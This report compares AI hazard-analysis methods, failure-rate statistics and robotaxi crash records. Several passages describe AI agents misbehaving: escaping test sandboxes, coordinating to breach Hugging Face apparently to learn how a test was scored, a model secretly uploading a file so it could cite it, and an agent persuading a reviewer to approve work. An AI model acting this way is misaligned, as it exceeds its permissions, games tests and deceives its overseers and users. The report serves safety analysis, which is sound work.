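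The team then assesses and reduces each risk in the usual way. One of Khlaaf's entries concerns a skin cancer classifier whose training pictures include too few people with darker skin. She rates the hazard as critical in severity and probable in frequency. But her paper does not cover how to determine such likelihoods, so the frequency rating is only an illustration.

The method takes time. Khlaaf's sample lists contain 8 groups of people, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which makes 8 × 19 × 7 = 1,064 combinations for one application, before counting the routes. Analysts could dismiss most of these quickly. But a company that sells a model to thousands of customers can't do the analysis for each of them, and many customers won't do it themselves.

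An operational domain also has to be enforceable. A car can keep its automated driving switched off in snow, but people can type almost anything into a chat window. The hospital can prevent this by giving doctors a button instead.

Agents raise a harder problem because they may take steps outside the domain to finish a task inside it. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, somebody asked an unreleased model for the names of lakes above a certain size, a task that an analyst would have little reason to consider hazardous. The model found the correct answer but then uploaded a file to the internet, without the user's knowledge, so that it could cite the file as a source.

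### Mylius's analysis of a research agent

It therefore makes sense to ask what an agent can do and who controls it, as well as what it is for. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) tried this on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. It found that the leading companies' safety frameworks described workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for finding hazards.

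The system in the study is an AI company that uses an agent for its own research. The agent works with confidential code, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this situation, with software and human reviewers checking the agent's work. Mylius drew a control structure of the company and looked for unsafe control actions and their causes, such as these:

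- The responsible team detects an attempted theft of code but delays the shutdown. Managers want the research finished, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them.
- The software tries to clear the agent's memory between tasks. A bug prevents this, and nothing checks whether the memory is really empty.
- The agent persuades a human reviewer to approve work that the reviewer would otherwise have rejected.

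Machine-learning experts in a workshop would probably think of the bug. They might not ask who has the authority to stop the agent, whereas STPA makes analysts consider what happens if somebody gives the stop command too late. Mylius says that other systematic methods might find these causes as well.

The evidence for STPA here is fairly limited. Mylius compared the results with a safety case that was not meant to be exhaustive, and no second team analysed the same system without STPA. The study used published descriptions rather than a real company's equipment. Mylius examined only 1 of 18 hazards in detail and took the list of hazards from a threat model that he assumed already existed. The study therefore shows that STPA can explain how a known hazard might arise, but provides less evidence on whether STPA finds hazards nobody has thought of.

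The choice of losses matters even more. All six losses in the study, including stolen research, fines and damage to reputation, fall on the AI company. Mylius notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as harm to national security. The study also leaves out testing done before the agent goes into use. An analyst who kept both limits would have had trouble anticipating the following summer's incidents, in which agents harmed outside organisations during testing.

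Mylius recommends that an AI company assign one or two people to a trial on a real system, record what it costs, and compare the hazards they find with those on the company's existing list. Google ran a similar trial on the reliability of its online services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google says that fixing them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

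Companies have since given more formal accounts of their methods. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites international risk management standards, including ISO 42001. But Khlaaf had already warned against confusing risk management with risk assessment. A management standard helps a company organise its work on risk, but someone still has to work out what could go wrong with a particular agent on a particular network.

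### What an analysis of the tests could have named

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had also breached three outside organisations during tests that people had configured wrongly.

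On 20 September a configuration error gave an OpenAI model in training limited access to the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists a report on unauthorised model activity that affected Australian government websites.

The tests had a fixed purpose even though the models did not. The companies chose the tasks, computers, network connections and staff on duty, so an analyst could have examined the whole arrangement much as they would a chemical plant. OpenAI's changes after July, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), suggest what such an analysis might have covered.

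| Hazard or cause | How an analyst could have found it | What would have remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach a real outside system | Ask what happens if the sandbox doesn't hold | Which system they would enter |
| A network restriction contains a mistake | Add an FMEA row for every restriction | Where the mistake is |
| Agents have access they don't need, or share services with other parts of the network | Draw everything an agent can reach or command | Which access would prove dangerous |
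| Staff stop the agents too late | Examine the timing of the stop command in STPA | How much time the staff would have |
| Agents communicate although they should be isolated | Ask what happens if the separation between them fails | That hundreds would cooperate, and why |

The table has the benefit of hindsight, but some of its entries also appear in documents written before the incidents. Mylius's 2025 hazard list included unauthorised communication channels, and OpenAI named undermining safeguards as a research category in April of that year. People had foreseen the general danger more than a year before the July attack.

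The details were much harder to foresee. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. An analyst might have listed "agents cheat on the test" as a hazard, but would hardly have predicted that hundreds of them would attack another company together to learn about the scoring. Engineers didn't need to predict this motive, because a restriction on outside access works the same way whatever an agent is trying to do.

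Identifying a hazard doesn't control it either. OpenAI had built a sandbox, so it had identified the possibility that agents would escape, but it put too much confidence in that safeguard. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the July attack made the company realise its safety assumptions were not strong enough. By September, OpenAI had tightened its network restrictions because agents had escaped, but a configuration error still let a model reach the internet.

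### OpenAI's proposal for training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases on training frontier models. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside the company or by customers.

The technical safeguards fall into three groups:

1. **Alignment.** Developers check the training tasks so that they don't reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit the test environment. They also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits at which training has to stop.
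2. **Containment.** Developers keep attacking their own sandboxes, and every service a model could touch during training, in order to find gaps.
3. **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person on duty and can pause the run automatically. Developers keep the records in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*) also summarises the guidelines' rules for the organisation. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve a run. Staff hold "pre-mortems", in which they imagine the run has gone wrong and explain why. The company accounts for the remaining risks, investigates incidents and later discloses them to the public.

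The pre-mortem comes closest to a search for hazards, but like the workshops in Mylius's study, it depends on what the staff can imagine. An STPA could provide the missing structure. Mowshowitz worries about relying on a list of risks. He thinks even full compliance would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, though it would be far better than current practice. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

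OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. It had also stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports a broader proposal from 30 November, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on how reliably they can monitor a model. Such a limit could reduce dangers that nobody has named, if the monitoring can detect them.

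### How the four approaches cope

Extending the established methods works best where somebody fixes what the system is used for, as the hospital does. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise ties a safety case to "a given context". A training run has such a context, but a chatbot open to the public barely has one. FMEA can still help with the equipment around the model, and would be a reasonable way to look for mistakes in network restrictions, whatever Khlaaf and Leveson think of applying it to the whole system.

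STPA suits agents better because it also covers managers, test staff and the stop command. It doesn't need a complete list of uses, but someone has to include losses to people outside the company in the analysis. An AI company that considers only its own losses may conclude that a weak sandbox is worth the risk.

Robustness, reliability and resilience offer some protection against causes that nobody identified, and the July incident shows how valuable early detection could be. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape. This was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to stop them. However, OpenAI tested the system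 on an incident it already knew about, and recovery may be impossible when the harm takes seconds, as with an uploaded file.

Guarding the model is the strongest of the four during training. Engineers can check a condition such as "no connection to the live internet" without understanding the model, much as they can with the block of airspace that contains Bloomfield and Rushby's drone. The September incident shows that they can still get the check wrong, but they can find and correct the mistake.

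This advantage shrinks after release, because customers want agents that can use the internet, send messages and change files. OpenAI says that alignment and system-level controls become more important as a model gains such access. The safety argument then depends more on the learned component, which engineers understand least. For a general-purpose agent with broad access, none of the four approaches can currently produce a convincing list of hazards. The most defensible course is to restrict access until somebody has analysed a particular use.

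### Comparing predictions with incidents

AI companies could test this conclusion by publishing their hazard analyses before deployment and comparing them with what happens later. They could start with a safety case that Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman discusses in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. His team named nine pathways to harm and wrote a couple of pages on each to argue that the risk was low. A later incident along one of these pathways would mean that the team had misjudged the risk or the safeguards, and an incident outside them would mean that it had missed a hazard.

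The entries would have to be specific, because one like "the model does something unexpected" would match every incident without being useful. A fair rule might be to count a hazard as identified only if its entry was precise enough to lead to a safeguard. Independent reviewers should decide this, since a company would be tempted to interpret its own list generously. To compare methods, one team could use STPA and another an ordinary workshop, with both teams sealing their lists before the system goes into use.

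The comparison also needs a good record of incidents. OpenAI now publishes reports on misaligned behaviour even before it has fully corrected the problem, but it still decides what to report. Mowshowitz wants attempts to count as incidents even when a safeguard stops them. This would give investigators many more cases to study without anyone having to be hurt.

In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation explains that international aviation rules direct accident investigators to find out what happened and prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame. AI companies that face lawsuits over each disclosure have less reason to be candid. Investigators of AI incidents would also need the original hazard analysis, because an incident report alone cannot show whether anybody foresaw the danger.

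## Can the failure rate of an AI component be known well enough?

A hazard analysis can establish that an automatic emergency brake may fail to detect a pedestrian, but the manufacturer also has to decide whether this happens rarely enough to sell the car. Making that decision with fault trees, safety integrity levels or the reliability formula R(t) requires a failure rate. A guarded design requires one too, because its safety claim depends on how often the backup fails.

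Leveson distrusts such numbers because software that fails on a given set of inputs will fail on them every time. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, accept this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). But they point out that a program receives inputs from its surroundings in an unpredictable order, so its errors occur at some average rate. A pedestrian detector may miss the same person in the same light every time, but nobody knows when that person will step into the road. The detector therefore has a failure rate, and the dispute is about whether anyone can measure it in time.

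### The 3/n rule

Engineers can put an upper limit on a failure rate even if they have never seen a failure. Let p be the probability that the brake fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

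p ≈ 3/n.

The same rule works for a rate per hour or per mile, with n as the number of hours or miles. At 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. One failure raises the 95 percent bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The guarded brake described earlier needed a backup that fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. The team needs 30,000 tests without a failure to support that claim. At five minutes each, the tests would take 2,500 hours, or about a year on a test track. On public roads, where somebody steps in front of the car once in 1,000 hours, the same evidence would take 30 million hours. But the track tests have to resemble real encounters, because running the same dummy across the same dry road 30,000 times gives evidence closer to that of one trial than of 30,000.

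### One failure in a billion hours

A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the usual one for catastrophic failures in aviation, requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of running a single copy of the system.

Butler and Finelli consider a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. They calculate that one copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and that even 10,000 copies running at once would need 114 years. They conclude that testing cannot establish rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour. Littlewood likewise finds, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety level, yet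 also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but extrapolating from one experiment suggests that reaching the target this way would take far too long. In that experiment, which Butler and Finelli examine, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

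Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. In one experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even when testing shows no joint failures, engineers can't safely assume independence. If each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

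The same difficulty applies to the guarded brake. If the detector causes 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses per hour and the backup fails on 1 in 10,000 of those misses, the combined rate is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. This calculation doesn't assume that the two fail independently, provided the team tests the backup on pedestrians the detector has missed. But the team needs 30,000 such misses, and at one per million hours, finding them on the road would take 30 billion hours, the same amount the 3/n rule requires to show a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ directly. Simulation can produce the cases faster, but the claim then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

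Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A program that handles one input a day could reach their target after 1.3 years of testing at a tenth of a second per input. An AI model that checks one maintenance report a day might qualify, but someone would have to supply and grade about 400 million realistic reports.

### Miles without a death

Road vehicles have a lower benchmark, because human drivers crash fairly often. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat human drivers in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. The table gives the distances at 95 percent confidence.

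| What the cars have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, with a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20 percent, if it is about this high | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent lower, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

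A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Google, whose project later became Waymo, had 55 test cars when Kalra and Paddock made this estimate. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the 11 billion mile figure, because the cars would cause about a hundred deaths over that distance. It matters more for a fleet that is much safer than human drivers. For a fleet with 80 percent fewer deaths, a simpler formula in the RAND report gives 78 million miles, which must be too low, since even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive 275 million.

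The death rate from human driving also changes. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was about 1.20 in 2024. A fleet that matched human drivers in one year might not match them ten years later.

### Why old evidence expires

The 3/n rule assumes that every trial tests the same system under the same conditions. If a carmaker retrains its detector, the new version strictly starts again at n = 0. Waymo's fleet adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so it would need more than 16 months to drive 275 million miles with one version. If the company changes its software more often than that, no version will complete the test. Injuries accumulate much faster than deaths, so a few weeks of driving could reveal a large rise in the injury rate.

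In practice, the old record keeps some value because the versions have much in common, but the rule gives no way to calculate that value. In their review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) suggest treating each update as a repair and comparing failure rates before and after it. They want engineers to retest whatever a change in the model, its data or its tools may have affected.

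Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes a separate failure probability for each range of inputs. A carmaker with separate rates for day and night could recalculate the average before selling its cars somewhere with longer winter nights. This doesn't help with conditions that are missing from the record. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper article on Waymo's crash figures, reports that in May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Millions of miles on city streets had not established how well the cars would handle freeway construction. Waymo also plans to enter Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, where its record from five mostly warm American metropolitan areas will be weaker evidence.

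### The robotaxi record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives injury-crash rates of 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers.

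The table gives approximate counts, calculated from the published rates and differences. The intervals come from a simple calculation that treats crashes as independent and the human rate as exact.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78–86% |
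| An injured pedestrian | 92 | 6 or 7 | 93% | 84–98% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The figures for all injuries and for airbags are now quite precise. The figure for serious injuries is still imprecise because it depends on about three crashes, but even the lower end of its interval is a large improvement.

Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that its rate is no higher. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell and died after another car hit them. Counting this death raises the distance needed to about 435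 million miles, even though the robotaxi may have done nothing wrong.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has checked an earlier part of the record, covering 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Crashes with injuries were 81 percent rarer, close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, however, the robotaxis crashed 4 percent more often than people did. This may be chance, since Waymo probably drove few miles there in those years, but it shows that a good average can hide a place where the cars do no better.

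### Objections to the comparison

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police reports and local mileage, then applies a 32 percent correction for unreported injury crashes. The reduction would still be about 74 to 77 percent without the correction, depending on how Waymo applies it.

The choice of roads matters much more. Against Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes would look only slightly better. The local benchmark is fairer because city streets have more junctions and pedestrians than motorways, but the 82 percent figure depends on that choice.

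Some critics object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think Waymo's lower accident rate mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Which part of the system prevents a crash matters little to someone crossing the road, but it matters to an engineer who wants the failure rate of the AI component. The fleet record measures the whole system, including its sensors, conventional safeguards and remote staff, so it can't show how often the learned detector makes a mistake that something else corrects.

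Empty cars may also improve the figures, because a crash can't injure anyone inside an empty robotaxi, whereas a conventional car always has a driver. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the fleet now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. This objection applies less to the results for pedestrians.

Koopman, a self-driving car specialist, warns that overall safety figures can serve as public relations and draw attention away from unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo had 797 crashes in six months under a federal reporting rule that counts any physical contact. Many were trivial, since 43 percent of the fleet's collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. David Harkey, president of IIHS, accepts that the cars are safer at their present scale but says the current data collection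 system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Finally, failures may come in clusters, perhaps because of a month of bad weather or a new route, which makes the simple intervals too narrow. Pan and colleagues show this effect in data on 479 occasions when test cars from four companies left autonomous mode in California between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling by about 2 percent a month, but after the researchers allowed for clustering, they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero. They could still do so for Cruise and Pony AI.

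### Reliability tests for agents

An AI agent that answers customers or edits files has no obvious unit for measuring its failure rate, as a car has the mile. Pan and colleagues suggest counting hours of work or calls to software tools. Without such a count, analysts can't calculate a rate from incident reports. For instance, the escapes from OpenAI's test environments show that agents can escape, but an analyst would also need the number of test runs that ended normally to work out how often they do.

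For now, most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and made tools fail at random.

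| Dimension | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Low in all models; smaller ones often did as well or better |
| Robustness | Does it cope with faults and changes? | Most coped well with broken tools, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Confidence matched average success better in newer models, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures |
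| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, while one that fails every time scores 1 because its outcome is predictable. Consistency matters in repeated work. An agent with an 80 percent chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it has only a 33 percent chance of succeeding all five times.

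Reliability rose with capability, but much more slowly. Over 24 months, the overall reliability score, which averages the first three dimensions, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average so that good scores on the other dimensions can't hide a rare disaster. The slow progress may not last, since a model that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent. The study used only one software setup per test and relied on a language model to judge violations.

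τ-bench also provides little information about rare failures. If an agent completed all 130 attempts without a serious violation, the 3/n rule would put its true rate of serious violations below 2.3 percent. But those are five attempts at each of 26 tasks, and attempts at the same task aren't fully independent. Counting only the 26 tasks raises the bound to about 11 percent.

### Severity and recovery

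Agents' failures also vary greatly in severity. Pan and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. They warn that severity is often heavy-tailed, meaning most violations are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 task in 100. Nearly all of these violations cost $10, but 1 task in 10,000 ends in a deleted database and a loss of $1 million. The average loss is about $100 per task. A team that tests 1,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of seeing no deletions. If it sees none, its estimate of the violation rate would be roughly right, but it would estimate the average loss at about 10 cents per task, which is a thousand times too low.

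The review therefore adds two dimensions to those of Rabanser and colleagues. Recoverability is whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure, and governability is whether they can audit and restrict the agent's decisions over time. A team can measure recoverability by the time it takes to notice and repair a failure, and by the share of unsafe actions that a safeguard blocks before they affect anything outside the system. If a tested backup can restore the deleted database within an hour, the company can tolerate a higher deletion rate. Leaks of confidential files have to be much rarer, because nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it.

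### Longer tasks and stricter success rates

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, also measures how long a task AI models can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 percent horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five.

A simple model shows why the stricter figure is shorter. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its chance of completing a task of length t is

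P(success) = 0.5^(t/H),

where H is its 50 percent horizon. For an invented agent with a horizon of ten hours, the results are:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

METR fits a curve to test results and doesn't assume a constant error rate, so its measured horizons needn't follow these ratios. An agent that notices and corrects its own errors could do better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. But an employer who hears that an agent can do ten-hour tasks should ask how often it succeeds and what happens when it fails.

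### How much evidence each risk needs

The amount of evidence needed depends on what a failure would do and whether anyone could correct it. The limits in this table are illustrative, because testing cannot answer Khlaaf's question of how much risk is tolerable.

| Use | Highest acceptable rate | Clean record needed | Where the evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that a person checks and can correct | 1 serious error in 100 tasks | 300 tasks | Ordinary tests on the user's own kind of work |
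| An agent that pays small refunds by itself | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 tasks | Varied trials, a cap on each payment and later audits |
| The emergency brake's backup | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | Track tests and recordings from cars in use |
| Deaths caused by a robotaxi fleet | 1 in 100 million miles | 300 million miles | A gradual release, with injuries as an early warning |
| Aircraft flight controls | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | No feasible test |

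For robotaxis, Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot projects and regulations that change as evidence arrives. A small fleet limits the harm done while that evidence is gathered. A hundred cars driving day and night cover about 22 million miles a year, so even if they were five times as deadly as human drivers, they would cause about one death a year. Over the same distance, human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about 83 crashes with injuries, so a year of driving is enough to show whether the robotaxis have far fewer. Regulators should still be careful about inferring the death rate from the injury rate, because a rare fault at high speed could kill several people while hardly changing the number of injuries.

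Butler and Finelli saw two choices for flight controls and liked neither. Engineers could accept a failure rate high enough to verify by testing, or they could stop trying to prove the rate by experiment. Aviation relies heavily on written requirements instead, but a learned component has no complete set of them, so at this level the safety claim would have to rest on conventional parts.

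## Is a robust, reliable and resilient system a safe one?

Even if engineers could show that a system fails only once in a billion hours, they would still need to check whether it is safe when it works. Robustness, reliability and resilience (R3) describe how well a system keeps doing its job, but the job itself may be dangerous. Holmes and Kannan leave open whether a system with these properties is therefore safe. The answer depends partly on logic and partly on how real systems have hurt people.

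### When better performance does more harm

Imagine a drone that sprays pesticide on a field. It has a spare rotor, completes 999 flights out of 1,000 and is back in the air minutes after a battery dies, so it is robust, reliable and resilient. But a footpath crosses the field, and somebody is walking on it during 1 flight in 50. Over a season of 400 flights, the drone sprays people on about 8 of them. A badly built drone that completed only half its flights would spray people on about 4.

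The probability of harm has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm | works) × P(works) + P(harm | fails) × P(fails).

"Works" means that the system performs its required function, and the vertical bar means "given that". Robustness, reliability and resilience all make the system work more of the time. This makes it safer only if it is less likely to cause harm when it works than when it fails. As P(works) approaches 1, the probability of harm approaches P(harm | works), which depends on what people require the system to do. For the drone, P(harm | works) is 1 in 50, and adding another spare rotor won't reduce it.

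An airliner that loses its flight controls will probably crash, and one with working controls rarely does, so cutting the controls' failure rate by a factor of ten removes about nine-tenths of the danger. Engineers of such systems can reasonably treat reliability and safety as almost the same thing.

At the other extreme, Leveson's unreliable but harmless machine shuts down at the slightest fault. Even its safety depends on its surroundings. For example, a train can safely stop at every fault on open track, but not when it is on fire in a tunnel.

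R3 therefore doesn't guarantee safety. Accident investigations give some idea of whether real AI-based systems are more like the drone or the airliner.

### Williston, 2016

On 7 May 2016 a truck turned left across a divided highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot. Neither the car nor its driver, Joshua Brown, braked. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof and killed Brown. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, and no mechanical problem affected either vehicle.

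Dobbe quotes Tesla's first explanation, that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. That sounds like a lack of robustness, but a camera that saw the trailer's side more clearly might not have helped. The NTSB found that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), a report by the US road safety regulator, explains why. The camera's software classified vehicles using a large collection of pictures of their rear ends, and the radar looked for vehicles moving along the road in the same direction as the car. The car braked automatically only if the camera and radar agreed.

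The system was reliable when measured against its specification. In NHTSA's track tests, the Tesla and a comparable Mercedes avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to crossing vehicles. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked said that it had designed its automatic brakes for crossing traffic. The agency closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

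The car lacked robustness, in the sense of coping with situations outside its training. It also lacked resilience, because nothing detected a problem and the human backup had stopped paying attention. In 37 minutes of automated driving, the system had detected Brown's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

Hazard analysis could have identified this problem from known facts. A research project for NHTSA had reported in 2011 that automatic brakes could not reliably respond to crossing vehicles. Tesla's manual reserved automatic steering for highways with entry and exit ramps, and the car had the map data to determine what kind of road it was on. An analyst who considered these facts, and the possibility that a driver would ignore the manual, could have written a simple constraint that automatic steering must not switch on where traffic can cross.

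The NTSB recommended such limits to manufacturers after the crash. Tesla made its warnings come sooner, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* covers a March 2019 crash in which another partly automated Tesla collided with a truck at a Florida intersection, killing one person.

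NHTSA later looked at Autopilot again and reached a harsher conclusion. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role. In December 2023 Tesla had recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8 percent of them had received the remedy by January 2026, although NHTSA had opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate.

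In 2017 the agency mainly wanted to know whether the system performed as designed. By 2024 it had far more crashes to study and was asking instead whether the design suited the people using it. Measuring reliability against the specification cannot answer that question.

### San Francisco, 2023

Autopilot did nothing to prevent the Williston crash. In San Francisco, a robotaxi worsened a pedestrian's injuries with a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk.

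On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software either kept the car in place or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on the type of impact. In this case, it wrongly registered a side impact and pulled the car over. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) notes that Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found no hardware or software failure.

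Pulling over was a resilience feature that quickly took the car from a disturbance to a stable state, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the name is misleading, because the definition requires only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk.

A different resilience feature limited the harm. The woman's body kept the car from moving normally, and one wheel began to spin. The software responded by entering a degraded mode, which stopped the car before it could drag her further, possibly for up to 30 metres. This protection worked even though the software had not detected that anyone was trapped.

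The system was not robust at close range. The car's body blocked part of the lidar's view just before the impact, and the software lost track of the woman, although her legs stayed visible in a side camera throughout.

In an STPA of the "pull over" command, analysts would ask when giving it is dangerous. One fairly obvious answer, for a car that may just have hit a pedestrian, is when somebody is under the car. This leads to the constraint that the car must stay where it is until somebody has checked underneath. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff to move. The staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

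Cruise's staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have tracked the woman through such a collision. They had a point about the tracking, but the constraint covers anyone under the car, so it doesn't depend on predicting how the person got there.

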